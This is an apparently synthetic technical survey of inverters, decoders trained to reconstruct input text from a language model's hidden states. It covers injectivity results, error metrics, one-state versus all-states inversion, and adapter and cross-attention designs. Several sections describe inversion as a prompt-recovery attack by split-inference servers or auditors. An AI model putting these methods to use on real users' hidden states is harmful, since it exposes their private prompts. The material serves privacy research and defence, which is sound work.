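# Architectures and training objectives for decoders that invert per-token hidden states into text

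## What an inverter is given and what it must produce

Hidden-state inversion reconstructs a text from the vectors that a language model computes while processing it. The model turns each piece of the text, called a token, into a list of numbers, transforms those lists many times, and uses the last of them to predict what comes next. The intermediate lists are the model's hidden states. Machines that share one model send hidden states to each other, and researchers save them to study how the model works. An inverter is a second system trained to turn the hidden states of the first, the target model, back into the text. Some published inverters recover nearly every word, while others recover about half the words of a 16-token text.

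### From a sentence to hidden states

*Prompt Inference Attack on Distributed Large Language Model Inference Frameworks* (Luo, Yu and Xiao, 2025) uses the example phrase "It is in the spirit". A tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and replaces each with its number. For GPT-2, an early OpenAI model with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, the numbers are 1026, 318, 287, 262, 4437. The model then looks up each number in a table to get a vector, the token's embedding. Inversion would be trivial at this point, because anyone with the table could find the row that matches the vector and so identify the token.

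The layers make inversion harder. Llama-3-8B, a Meta model used in many inversion experiments, has 32 of them. In each layer, attention mixes information between positions. For every position, it computes a set of weights over the positions in the text and adds in a weighted average of what they hold. A small feed-forward network then transforms each position's vector separately. The hidden state for a given position and layer is the vector at that position after that layer. In Llama-3-8B, it has 4,096 entries.

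GPT-2 and Llama learn to predict the next token, so their attention has to be causal, meaning that no position may draw on later ones. A mask enforces this by adding minus infinity to the attention score of every later position, which makes its weight exactly zero. After layer 1, then, the state at "in" depends on "It", "is" and "in" and on nothing else. Layer 2 builds its state for "in" from the layer-1 states at those same three positions, none of which holds anything from "the" or "spirit", and the same reasoning carries up through every layer. Write t₁, …, tₙ for the tokens and h(i, ℓ) for the hidden state at position i after layer ℓ. Then

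h(i, ℓ) = F(t₁, …, tᵢ; ℓ),

where F stands for the target model up to layer ℓ. Replace "spirit" with "letter" and the first four states stay the same at every layer. Replace "It" with "He" and all five change.

### The task and the training pairs

The inverter receives h(1, ℓ), …, h(n, ℓ), usually from a single layer, and must output t₁, …, tₙ. Some inverters, such as *Rep2Text* (2025), receive only the last token's state. In *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, Dong, Meng and colleagues (2025) frame the task as a search over all possible texts for the one whose hidden states lie closest to the observed ones. An exhaustive search is infeasible, because even a five-token text has roughly 3 × 10²⁵ candidates with Llama-3's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens.

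A trained inverter replaces the search with a learned reverse map. Its builder runs texts through the target model, stores the states, and pairs each set of states with the tokens that produced it. These tokens serve as the labels, so no manual labeling is needed. Training then usually adjusts the inverter's parameters to raise the probability it assigns to the true tokens given the stored states. The training set can be large. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) used 8.8 million passages from MS MARCO, a public collection of web text.

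Most inverters have two parts. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) defines an inverter as an adapter plus a decoder. The adapter is a small trained network that maps a hidden state to vectors the decoder accepts as input, and the decoder outputs tokens. In that paper, the adapter produces pseudo-tokens, which are vectors that take the place of word embeddings but carry hidden-state content. A decoder can also take in the states by cross-attention, which lets it look up a separate set of vectors while generating tokens.

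An inverter can produce text in two basic ways. Per-position decoding predicts the token at each position from the hidden states without feeding back earlier predictions. Autoregressive decoding writes the text token by token, so the choice of "spirit" can depend on the earlier words "It is in the". Training an autoregressive decoder generally involves teacher forcing, in which the decoder receives the true preceding tokens instead of its own predictions. In use, the true tokens are unavailable, so the decoder relies on its own predictions. Beam search reduces the effect of a wrong choice by keeping the several most probable partial texts at each step instead of only the best one. Re-encoding checks a candidate text by running it through the target model and comparing its hidden states with the observed ones.

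### Who builds inverters, and with what access

Privacy researchers build inverters to test whether split inference keeps prompts private. In split inference, the user's machine holds the tokenizer, the embedding table and the first few layers of a model, and other people's machines hold the rest. The user's machine sends out only hidden states, not the prompt. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) describes the assumption behind this arrangement, that hidden states are too opaque for anyone to recover the text, and points out that the privacy argument fails if this assumption is false.

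The attacker's capabilities vary between studies. In Luo and colleagues' study, the attacker runs one of the servers and also has the ordinary user software, so it can submit its own prompts and collect the states that arrive at its server. This black-box access lets it make training pairs without knowing the weights of the layers it does not host. Their attacks recovered more than 90% of the tokens with unlimited queries and a stock of example texts, and typically more than half with few queries and no example texts. Dong and colleagues also consider an outside auditor who receives hidden states to screen a model for factual errors or unsafe behaviour and secretly keeps a copy.

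White-box access means having the target model's weights as well as the hidden states. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* uses this access to adjust a trial input until its states match the leaked ones. Training an inverter requires only the ability to send texts to the target model and observe their states. Re-encoding falls between the two, since it requires running new candidate texts through the target model after the states have leaked.

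Unlike attackers, interpretability researchers run the target model themselves, with full access to its states, and usually know the input already. They want to learn what the states contain. Li and colleagues studied verbalization methods, which use a second language model to describe hidden states in plain language, and suspected that the descriptions might only reflect the input text. To test this, they trained an inverter to reconstruct the text from the states, then gave that text to an ordinary language model with no access to the states and asked it the same questions. It did about as well as the verbalizer on most of them. It scored 0.82 on questions about a country's currency, against 0.79 for the verbalizer with all the hidden states, and 0.76 against 0.84 on which sport an athlete plays. An inverter can still be useful for this purpose if it gets a few words wrong, but errors matter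 more to an attacker looking for a name or a dosage.

### Do the states hold enough information?

An inverter cannot distinguish two texts that produce identical hidden states. *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves that the map from texts to last-token hidden states is almost surely injective, meaning that it never sends two different texts to the same state. This holds for the model as a whole even though several of its components, taken individually, map different inputs to the same output.

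The theorem requires a causal decoder-only transformer (the GPT and Llama type) with a finite vocabulary and a limit on text length. The model's components must be real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness that common activation functions such as GELU satisfy. Its parameters must be initialized randomly from a continuous distribution, and training must consist of a finite number of gradient-descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1.

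In the proof, Nikolaou and colleagues fix two different texts and treat the squared distance between the texts' last-token states as a function of the model's parameters. This function is also real-analytic, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. They rule out the first case by constructing one setting of the parameters that gives the two texts different states. A random initialization therefore has probability zero of making the texts collide. They then show that a gradient step cannot shrink a region of parameter space to a set with no volume, so training does not create collisions either. Because there are finitely many texts within the length limit, the result holds for all pairs at once.

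"Almost surely" means with probability one, which is weaker than "always". A dart thrown at a board has probability zero of hitting a line with no width, even though the line exists. Collisions can also be built deliberately. If two vocabulary items have the same embedding, the model cannot distinguish texts that differ only in which of the two they use.

The theorem is about the last token's final state, but it also covers the complete set of states at any layer, because the model computes the final state from them. It also holds at each position, so once the earlier tokens are known, the state at position i uniquely identifies token i. This makes exact recovery possible by testing candidate tokens. Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that missing information is not the reason an inversion method fails.

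For a trained inverter that conclusion is mostly right, but it needs three qualifications. The theorem is about real numbers, while computers store hidden states with finite precision. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) repeats this caveat when it extends the result to a model's output probabilities. In practice ordinary precision seems to be enough. Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions among about 5 billion pairs of texts, and none after rounding the models' weights to 4 bits. Rounding the hidden states themselves can cause collisions, because nearby vectors can round to the same values. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) reports no collisions with states at 8 bits but a modest number at 4 bits, mostly in deeper layers.

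Noise also limits the guarantee of exact recovery. For a given preceding text, each possible next token produces a different hidden state. Nikolaou and colleagues show that exact recovery survives any disturbance smaller than half the distance between the two closest states. Their theorem establishes that this distance is above zero but not how large it is, so a defender can remove the guarantee by adding enough noise.

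The last qualification matters most for building inverters. Injectivity means that a reverse map exists, but not that a network of reasonable size can learn it from a reasonable number of examples. Good encryption is also injective, and nobody learns to read it from pairs of messages and ciphertexts. Hidden states are far easier to invert, but how easy depends on what the inverter receives. Li and colleagues got high-fidelity reconstructions from all of a text's states and noticeably worse ones from a single state, even though the theorem applies to a single last-token state.

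Dong and colleagues found inversion harder at deep layers and attributed this partly to lost features. If the theorem holds for these models, the features are still there but harder to recover. Their results at layer 8 of Llama-2-7B suggest how much the method can matter. They ran two white-box searches on the states of the same 479 short prompts. Adjusting the input vectors directly recovered 6% of the prompts without error, while adjusting weights on a fixed set of basis vectors recovered 48%. Missing information cannot explain the difference, since both searches used the same states.

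### Three ways to count errors

Token accuracy is the share of positions where the recovered token matches the true one. Token F1 measures the overlap between recovered and true tokens regardless of order. It is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of recovered tokens that belong to the true text) and recall (the share of true tokens recovered). Exact match is the share of texts recovered without error.

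Suppose an inverter drops one word from "It is in the spirit" and returns "It is the spirit". Only the first two positions match, so token accuracy is 2 out of 5, or 40%. All four recovered tokens occur in the original, so precision is 100%, recall is 80% and token F1 is 89%. Exact match is zero. If the inverter returns "It is in spirit the" instead, token accuracy is 60% and token F1 is 100%.

The choice of measure can reverse the ranking of two methods. In Dong and colleagues' comparison at layer 8, one search had 6% exact match and a token F1 of 88, while another had 48% exact match and a token F1 of 83. The first made small errors in nearly every prompt, while the second got about half the prompts entirely right but did worse than the first on the others.

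Length drives exact match and token accuracy apart as well. If an inverter gets each token right with probability p, and its errors are independent, it gets a whole text of n tokens right with probability pⁿ. At 99% token accuracy:

| Length of text | Calculation | Expected exact match |
|---|---|---|
| 26 tokens | 0.99²⁶ | about 77% |
| 89 tokens | 0.99⁸⁹ | about 41% |

Dong and colleagues tested a trained inverter on two sets of prompts with these average lengths. To reach 77% on the longer texts, an inverter would have to cut its errors from 1 token in 100 to about 3 in 1,000.

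Real errors are not independent, however. On the shorter prompts, Dong and colleagues report a token F1 of 96.9 and an exact match of 61%. Treating F1 as a rough stand-in for token accuracy, the formula predicts 44%. On the longer prompts, F1 was 65.8 and the formula predicts practically no exact matches, but 13% of the texts were recovered exactly. Part of the gap comes from averaging, since a set with a mean length of 89 tokens includes short prompts that are easier to recover whole. The rest is probably because errors are concentrated in some texts, leaving others intact.

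## One hidden state or one for every token

"Hidden-state inversion" refers to two tasks that differ greatly in difficulty. In all-states inversion, the inverter receives a hidden state for every token and identifies the tokens. In one-state inversion, it receives only the last token's state and reconstructs the whole text. For "It is in the spirit", all-states inversion uses five vectors, while one-state inversion uses only the vector at "spirit". Published accuracies for the two tasks differ so much that ranking inverters across both mostly shows which task each one attempted.

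### What the alignment gives

*Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* describes the all-states task as inverting a matrix with one row per token, in text order, so the number of rows gives the length of the text. Each layer of a transformer adds its output to the vector it received, so the embedding of token i remains one term in the sum that makes up row i. An inverter can therefore work row by row, choosing which of about 128,000 vocabulary items best explains each row, given the rows before it.

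This split makes the search much smaller. Someone who can run the target model could try every vocabulary item at position 1, keep the one whose state matches row 1, and move on to position 2. With Llama-3's vocabulary, recovering five tokens this way would take at most about 640,000 trials. With only the last state, they could not check each token separately, because a candidate text's last state matches exactly only if all five tokens are right. The search could then take up to 3 × 10²⁵ trials. A trained inverter does not run these trials, but the alignment between tokens and states still lets it learn how one token affects one state instead of how a whole text affects a single vector.

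All-states inversion also gives the inverter redundant evidence. "It" affects all five states and "in" affects three, so an inverter that misreads one state can find traces of the same token in later ones. In one-state inversion, information about "It" reaches the vector at "spirit" only through attention, which mixes it with information about the other words. The inverter has to work out from that mixture which words came before "spirit" and in what order.

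Training rewards the target model for predicting the next token, not for keeping a record of the text in the last state. After "It is in the spirit", the next word is probably "of", and a model could predict that from "in the spirit" alone. The theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues implies that "It is" almost surely affects the last state, but the effect may be small.

### The same target model, with one state and with all of them

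Li and colleagues came closest to a controlled comparison. They trained two inverters on MS MARCO passages to invert hidden states from layer 15 of the chat-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. One received the states of all tokens and the other only the last token's. Both used a second copy of that model as the decoder, adapted with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. The test texts were short fragments about subjects such as countries, athletes and products, from a dataset that neither inverter had trained on.

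Li and colleagues scored the reconstructions with BLEU, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how many of the output's runs of one to four words also occur in the original. A single wrong word can break four four-word runs, so BLEU falls faster than token accuracy. The all-states inverter scored 95.46 and the one-state inverter 6.47. When they repeated the experiment with Mistral's Ministral-8B as both target and decoder, the scores were 95.88 and 3.49.

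One of the test fragments was "after moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005." Given all the hidden states, the inverter reproduced the fragment exactly, except that it capitalized the first letter. Given only the last state, it returned "The team moved to their new stadium at Toyota Center in 2007." This kept the team's move to a new stadium but got the stadium and year wrong. The capital letter may come from the training data, since web passages usually begin at the start of a sentence and these fragments often do not.

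The comparison is not perfectly controlled. The one-state inverter trained with five times the learning rate and four times the batch size, and it went through the data twice, while the all-states inverter stopped after about one pass. The extra training probably did not hurt the one-state inverter, but a poorly chosen learning rate could have. There is some evidence that it was a weak inverter. Li and colleagues also trained T5-Base, a much smaller Google model with a separate encoder and decoder, on the same single states, and it scored 13.34, about twice Llama's score, even though its training had not converged after two days. The choice of inverter therefore matters for one-state inversion, but the better of the two still trails the all-states result by 82 points.

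### Scoring the text by the questions it can answer

Li and colleagues also ran their question-answering test on the texts from both kinds of inverter. They gave the reader, an ordinary Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, only the recovered text and the question, and counted an answer as correct if the right word appeared anywhere in its first 20 tokens. The last column of the table gives the reader's score on the true text.

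| Question | One state, Llama inverter | One state, T5-Base inverter | All states | True text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency of a country | 0.23 | 0.44 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Country of a food | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Athlete's position | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Athlete's sport | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Maker of a product | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Constellation of a star | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.42 | 0.43 |

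With text recovered from all the hidden states, the reader scored within 0.01 of its score with the original text on every question. Li and colleagues got nearly the same all-states scores from layer 7, so this result does not depend on choosing a favorable layer. With text recovered from one state, the reader's score fell by between a third and nearly nine-tenths.

These scores show whether inversion preserved the detail a question depends on, but they are a poor measure of how well it preserved the rest of the text. A reconstruction that kept the country and garbled everything else could still get full marks on the currency question, while one that got only the country wrong would usually get none.

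The reader's own knowledge also affects the result. It answers only 43% of the constellation questions correctly from the true text, so the 42% from all states is close to the best possible score. On the sport question, it is right almost half the time from one-state text, probably because there are few professional sports and a garbled sentence can still be recognizably about one of them. T5-Base doubled Llama's BLEU score but scored only 0.02 higher on the sport question and did worse on athletes' positions. A low score shows that this inverter failed to recover the detail, which may still be in the hidden state.

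### How much of a text comes back from one state

*Rep2Text* gives the fullest measurements of one-state inversion. Its inverter maps the last token's state to several pseudo-tokens and passes them to a decoder, whose weights stay frozen in the main experiments. The training set had 640,000 Wikipedia passages, cut to a fixed length. A separate adapter was trained for each length, so the inverter didn't have to predict the length of the text. The test set had 1,000 passages.

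The main score is ROUGE-1, which measures overlap in single words regardless of order and is close to token F1. ROUGE-2 does the same for pairs of neighbouring words. At 16 tokens, with Llama-3.1-8B as both target and decoder, ROUGE-1 was 0.48. With the same decoder and the best layer of each target model, the score was 0.46 for Llama-3.2-3B, 0.55 for Mistral-7B and 0.64 for Gemma-7B.

*Rep2Text* includes a control to check whether a fluent decoder could guess many of these words, since Wikipedia passages resemble one another. Training the inverter on states paired with unrelated texts lowered token F1 from 0.48 to 0.09, so most of the recovered words come from the state.

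One true text in the 16-token set was the start of a Wikipedia page listing people with the same name: "Rob James may refer to: Rob James (singer) (". The inverter wrote "Mark Jones Mark Jones may refer to: Mark Jones (singer) (". It got the type of page, the sentence pattern and the word "singer" right, but the name wrong each time. ROUGE-1 for this pair is only 0.4.

As texts get longer, the recovered text loses the original's wording faster than its topic. The topic score in the table is a rating by OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini of how well the recovered text keeps to the original's subject, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

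| Length in tokens | Target and decoder | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | Topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.62 | 0.42 | 0.93 |
| 16 | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.48 | 0.28 | 0.91 |
| 32 | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.40 | 0.18 | 0.86 |
| 64 | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.82 |
| 128 | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.72 |
| 256 | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.68 |

The change of model in the last two rows accounts for little of the drop, since Llama-3.2-3B scored 0.46 on ROUGE-1 at 16 tokens. ROUGE-1 stays level at 0.30 from 128 to 256 tokens, but much of that score probably comes from words such as "the" and "of", which any two long passages share. It is therefore weak evidence that the inverter recovers 30% of a text at any length. ROUGE-2, which common words inflate less, falls to 0.07. The control with unrelated texts covered only 16-token passages, so the score from guessing alone at 256 tokens is unknown.

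The topic scores need some caution too, because rating topic is a looser test than matching words, and five human annotators who rated 200 of the outputs were slightly stricter on topic than GPT-4.1-mini. Still, the pattern agrees with the examples, where the output keeps a sentence's subject and form but changes the details.

Changing the inverter did not help much. *Rep2Text* compares decoders from 3 to 72 billion parameters on the same Mistral-7B states, and the smallest scored 0.52 on ROUGE-1 while the largest scored 0.51. It also tests Vec2Text, an older inverter designed for sentence embeddings and built on T5-Base, on passages of up to 32 tokens. On the states of Llama-3.1-8B, Vec2Text scored 0.37 on ROUGE-1 and the *Rep2Text* inverter scored 0.36, although the *Rep2Text* inverter had the higher token F1, 0.39 to 0.29. On BLEU, measured from 0 to 100, Vec2Text scored 14 and the *Rep2Text*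 inverter 12, close to the 13 that Li and colleagues got from T5-Base on different texts. Since such different inverters had similar scores, the difficulty seems to lie in the single state more than in any one design.

### Is one vector too small?

A single vector has enough room for texts of the lengths in these experiments, so lack of room can't be the explanation. Picking one token from a vocabulary of about 128,000 takes just under 17 bits, so 16 tokens take about 271 bits, or fewer if the text is predictable. A Llama-3.1-8B hidden state has 4,096 entries of 16 bits each, or 65,536 bits in total. That is about 240 times what 16 tokens need and 15 times what 256 tokens need.

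The same reasoning gives an upper limit on how many tokens one vector could store. For a vector with d entries of b bits each and a vocabulary of V tokens, the limit is

L ≤ d × b / log₂ V,

or about 3,860 tokens for Llama-3.1-8B. The formula comes from Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, who also measured how much of this room a model can use. They put one trainable vector in front of a text, froze the language model, and adjusted the vector by gradient descent until the model predicted every token of the text correctly. Each text got its own vector. Llama-3.1-8B could reproduce up to 1,568 tokens from a single vector with at least 99% of tokens correct, and up to 792 tokens when the text was a string of random words.

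The model could have predicted some of those 1,568 tokens without the vector. Counting only the extra tokens that the vector made predictable, Kuratov and colleagues found an average gain of about 1,094 tokens on passages from books, or 28% of the theoretical limit. So much of the theoretical capacity is unusable in practice, but the rest is far more than enough for 16 tokens.

In that experiment, the model still predicted each token with access to the preceding ones. In *Exploring the Latent Capacity of LLMs for One-Step Text Generation*, Mezentsev and Oseledets (2025) removed that access. To encode a text of N tokens, they fed a frozen model one vector, e, followed by N − 1 copies of another vector, m. They ran the model once and took its prediction at position i as token i. Gradient descent adjusted e and m for up to 5,000 steps to make the predictions match the text. Llama-3.1-8B produced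 up to 724 tokens of natural text this way with at least 99% accuracy. When all texts had to share the same m, so that only e could hold information specific to a text, it still produced 362 tokens.

Mezentsev and Oseledets also tried copying a single vector to every position, which failed almost at once, with 45% accuracy on two-token texts and 17% on four-token texts. If every position holds the same vector, attention averages identical contents, and the average is the same whatever the weights are. In Llama models, position affects only those weights, so all positions stay identical through every layer and the model has to predict the same token everywhere. The failure therefore isn't evidence that a single vector has too little room. One distinct vector at the start is enough to make the positions differ.

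In these experiments, a frozen Llama-3.1-8B can write out hundreds of tokens from one suitable vector, so a similar frozen decoder can certainly write 16. The difficulty of one-state inversion is therefore finding a way to get from the hidden state to a suitable vector.

Gradient descent builds the optimized vector using the true text and the same model that will later decode it, so each step moves the vector toward one from which that model outputs the right tokens. A hidden state comes from one pass through the target model, which was trained to predict the next token. In the example from Wikipedia, the text breaks off after "(singer) (", where the next word may well be "born", whoever the singer is. This prediction depends heavily on the page being a list of people and very little on whether the man is Rob James or Mark Jones. The two names must produce different states, but the difference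 can be small and easy for an inverter to miss. This would also explain why topic survives better than wording, since a passage's topic affects nearly every word that could follow.

An inverter also cannot optimize vectors for a text it does not know, so it has to learn one mapping that works for all texts. Mezentsev and Oseledets point out that this is hard in the set-up of Kuratov and colleagues, where optimizing for the same text from different starting points often gives vectors that are far apart, and vectors between them fail to reproduce the text. In their own one-pass set-up, they could connect the solutions for a text by curved paths of vectors that do reproduce it, at most 1.2 times as long as a straight line. They take this as a hopeful sign that a network could learn to produce such vectors, though they did not train one.

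The adapter in *Rep2Text* has to learn a similar mapping, from hidden states to vectors that a frozen decoder can turn into text. Doubling its training set from 320,000 to 640,000 passages raised token F1 at 16 tokens from 0.477 to 0.505. The hidden states were the same in both runs, so they already contained the information behind this gain, and the adapter needed more data to extract it.

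## Feeding hidden states to the decoder

Inverters usually start from a decoder pretrained on ordinary text, which takes word embeddings as input. A hidden state may have the wrong length for such a decoder. For example, a state from Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 entries, while T5-Base accepts vectors of 768. A hidden state's entries may also be far too large. Dong and colleagues found that the largest entries in Llama-3-8B's middle-layer states ran into the hundreds, whereas the entries of its word embeddings are mostly well below 1. A state from the middle of a model also no longer stands for a single word, because attention has mixed in information from earlier words.

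Inverters feed hidden states to the decoder in four ways. An adapter can turn the state into pseudo-tokens and place them at the decoder's input. A copy of the target model can serve as the decoder and receive the state, unchanged, at an early layer. In an encoder–decoder, an encoder processes the states and the decoder reads the result through cross-attention. The decoder's self-attention layers can also include the state as an extra item alongside the tokens generated so far.

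### Pseudo-tokens from an adapter

*Rep2Text* borrows its design from LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures by mapping image features into a language model's embedding space. Take the last state of a 16-token text in Llama-3.1-8B, with a second Llama-3.1-8B as the decoder. Call the state h and the number of pseudo-tokens k, which is 16 here. The adapter computes

h₁ = GELU(W₁ · LN(h) + b₁)

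h₂ = W₂ · h₁ + b₂

xⱼ = LN(Wₛ · h + gⱼ · h₂[j]) for j = 1, …, k.

LN is layer normalization, which shifts and rescales a vector so that its entries have a standard mean and spread. This removes the difference in scale. W₁ and b₁ then reduce the 4,096 entries to 2,048. GELU, a smooth function that lets positive values through and suppresses negative ones, makes the map nonlinear. W₂ and b₂ expand the result to 65,536 entries. The adapter cuts these into 16 pieces of 4,096, where h₂[j] is the jth piece.

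The last line adds a skip path, which carries the original state around the two layers. The gate gⱼ sets how much of the layers' output is added to it. When the target model and the decoder use vectors of the same length, as they do here, Wₛ is the identity matrix. Otherwise, Wₛ is a trained matrix that maps h to the decoder's vector length.

The skip path contributes the same vector to every pseudo-token, so only the gated part can make them differ. Without the gated part, the decoder would receive 16 copies of one vector, an arrangement that failed when Mezentsev and Oseledets tried it.

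The decoder's input starts with the 16 pseudo-tokens, followed by the embeddings of a system prompt and a user prompt. The decoder then writes the text. Later positions can attend to earlier ones, so every word it writes can draw on all 16 pseudo-tokens. The pseudo-tokens pass through the decoder's 32 layers just as words would.

In this set-up, W₁ and W₂ have about 143 million trained parameters, less than 2% of the decoder's 8 billion. Training backpropagates the output error through the frozen decoder to the pseudo-tokens and updates only the adapter.

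After training the adapter alone, *Rep2Text* also tests training it further together with the decoder, using LoRA for the decoder. This improved the word-overlap scores and slightly raised the rating for sentence structure, but left the ratings for names and topic about the same. *Rep2Text* concludes that the adapter achieves most of the alignment by itself.

The comparison changes two things at once, because the joint stage adapted the decoder and also used 960,000 additional passages. Doubling the training data had already raised token F1 by about 0.03 with the decoder frozen, so the extra passages alone might explain the improvement. Adapting the decoder and using two and a half times as much data together brought only a small gain, so the result is more useful as a rough ceiling on the benefit of either change, unless the joint stage was poorly tuned.

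### Expanding one vector into several

Computing 16 pseudo-tokens from one state probably helps because an attention head can then draw on different vectors for different words, whereas with a single pseudo-token it can change only how much of that vector it adds in. The adapter can also learn to put material about the opening words in one vector and material about the ending in another. The 16 pseudo-tokens cannot hold more information than the state does, and the decoder does not need them for capacity, since Kuratov and colleagues got a frozen Llama-3.1-8B to reproduce more than 1,500 tokens from a single vector.

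Earlier inverters used several input vectors for a more practical reason. In *Language Model Inversion* (2023), Morris, Zhao and colleagues inverted a model's output probabilities instead of its hidden states. The model gave one probability for each of 32,000 vocabulary items, but the inverter accepted vectors of 768 entries, so they split the list into 42 pieces. Each piece held a separate part of the list, whereas all of *Rep2Text*'s pseudo-tokens come from the same 4,096 numbers.

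*Rep2Text* trained adapters with 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 pseudo-tokens on 16-token texts. Scores rose up to 16 pseudo-tokens and fell at 32, a drop *Rep2Text* attributes to repetitive information in the extra vectors. Its other experiments therefore use one pseudo-token for each token to be recovered.

Raising k also enlarges the adapter, so the improvement might have come from the added weights. With 2,048 entries in h₁, W₂ has about 8 million entries for one pseudo-token and 134 million for 16. Another test in *Rep2Text* suggests that adding pseudo-tokens helps in a way that adding weights alone does not. It kept the size of the adapter's output fixed and widened h₁ from half the length of the state to eight times its length, or from 2,048 to 32,768 entries. This made the adapter about 16 times as large, but word overlap improved only slightly and the ratings for meaning barely changed.

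### Raw states in a copy of the target model

An inverter needs no adapter if its decoder already works with vectors like the target model's. *LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2026) trains a copy of the target model to answer questions about hidden states inserted into it. Li and colleagues reused the LatentQA code for inversion, with the original text as the desired output.

In their set-up, a state from layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct goes into the first layer of the decoder, a second copy of the model. The state has the same 4,096 entries when it leaves the target model and when it enters the decoder. For a text of n tokens, the all-states inverter inserts n states. The one-state inverter reserves a position with a special token and replaces that token's vector with the state. The decoder then writes the text after the inserted states.

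This probably works because a layer-15 state still contains the word embedding, along with everything that earlier layers added to it, in a form that the copy's weights can partly use. The first layers normally receive vectors to which little has been added, so the decoder has to be trained to use these states fully.

Li and colleagues did this with LoRA. For a weight matrix W, LoRA uses

W + (α / r) · B · A

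and trains only A and B. They set r to 16 and α to 32. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it has 16.8 million entries, while B is 4,096 by 16 and A is 16 by 4,096, or 131,072 entries together. They added such matrices to the attention layers, the feed-forward networks and the final layer that scores the vocabulary. In *Rep2Text*, the conversion takes place in front of a frozen decoder, while here it takes place inside the decoder's own weights.

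The all-states inverter built this way scored 95 BLEU, so near-perfect recovery of short fragments doesn't require an adapter. But it may require a decoder closely related to the target. Raw insertion works only if the two models use vectors of the same length, and even then the entries can mean different things in each model.

Li and colleagues tested this with question answering, using the same kind of insertion. They trained Ministral-8B, which also uses 4,096-entry vectors, to answer questions from all of Llama's hidden states. The Ministral decoder correctly answered 0% of the questions about currencies and 20% of those about athletes' sports, compared with 79% and 84% for a Llama decoder. When given Llama's hidden states for a text about paella in the Balearic Islands, the Ministral decoder named Japan as the dish's country of origin.

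*Rep2Text*, by contrast, worked across model families. Its adapter passed Mistral-7B's states to a Llama-3.1-8B decoder and reached 0.52 on ROUGE-1, compared with 0.48 for Llama's own states at the same layer. This suggests that an adapter can learn to translate between models where inserting raw states fails, but the two experiments also differ in other ways. The Ministral decoder gave adequate answers on data like its training data and failed on unfamiliar texts, while the *Rep2Text* scores come from the same kind of Wikipedia passages that the adapter trained on. Li and colleagues also reused the training settings they had chosen for Llama and acknowledge that better training might have helped.

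### An encoder and cross-attention

Dong and colleagues treat inversion as translation from hidden states into text. Their inverter uses T5-Base, which has an encoder that processes an input text and a decoder that writes an output text. The encoder takes word embeddings of 768 entries, so a projection module first maps each 4,096-entry hidden state to a 768-entry vector. The encoder then receives these vectors, one per token, in place of word embeddings.

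The encoder's attention has no causal mask, so every position can draw on every other. This suits all-states inversion. In "It is in the spirit", the encoder can combine evidence about "It" from all five states before the decoder generates any text. The encoder again outputs one 768-entry vector per position, denoted m₁, …, mₙ.

The decoder then reads them by cross-attention. Suppose the vector at its current position is y. A cross-attention layer computes a query q = W_Q · y, and for each encoder vector a key kᵢ = W_K · mᵢ and a value vᵢ = W_V · mᵢ. The weight on position i is

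aᵢ = exp(q · kᵢ) / (exp(q · k₁) + … + exp(q · kₙ)),

and the layer adds a₁v₁ + … + aₙvₙ, after a final linear map, to y. A large weight on m₅ means that the decoder is drawing mostly on the fifth position, where the state for "spirit" went in. Every decoder layer has its own matrices and does this several times in parallel. The encoder runs only once per text, and its output stays the same while the decoder writes.

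This inverter uses both input mapping and cross-attention. The projection converts hidden states into pseudo-tokens for the encoder, and the decoder cross-attends to the encoder's output. An inverter that uses cross-attention may therefore still need an adapter.

Dong and colleagues report that the projection module improved F1 by 32.81% with states from the middle of GPT-2. They probably chose GPT-2 for its size. The smallest version's 768-entry states fit T5-Base without conversion, unlike Llama's 4,096-entry states, so the decoder can be tested with and without the projection.

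They report the result in one sentence, without specifying whether 32.81% is an increase in points or a percentage of the earlier score. For example, an F1 of 60 would rise to about 93 if the increase is in points, or to about 80 if it is proportional. Since F1 cannot exceed 100, the inverter without the projection scored at most 67 if the increase is in points and 75 if it is proportional. Either way, matching lengths were not enough to make the states good input for T5.

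The test doesn't show why the projection helps. The projection can rescale the entries, rearrange them into directions that T5 can use, and add trained weights to the inverter. If scale were the main problem, layer normalization alone might bring much of the gain. The effect may also differ in size for other target models. Still, the result fits Li and colleagues' experiments. Their Llama decoder needed no projection for Llama's states, but T5 had been trained only on text and had never processed anything like GPT-2's states.

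### The state inside the decoder's own attention

A decoder can also attend to a state without a separate encoder. *InversionView* (Huang, Panwar and colleagues, 2024) builds such a decoder to generate different inputs that produce similar vectors, but the same architecture could also be used for ordinary inversion.

In one of their experiments, the vectors come from GPT-2 Small and have 768 entries. They are the outputs of individual attention heads and feed-forward networks, which are parts of a layer, though in another experiment the same design also takes full hidden states. One decoder serves 157 places in GPT-2, so it needs to know where a vector came from. A trained label of 157 entries provides this, and joining it to the vector gives 925 entries. Call the result z. It passes through six small networks, each of which computes

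z ← z + MLP(LN(z)),

where MLP is a two-layer network with a simple nonlinear function in between. The vector still has 925 entries at the end.

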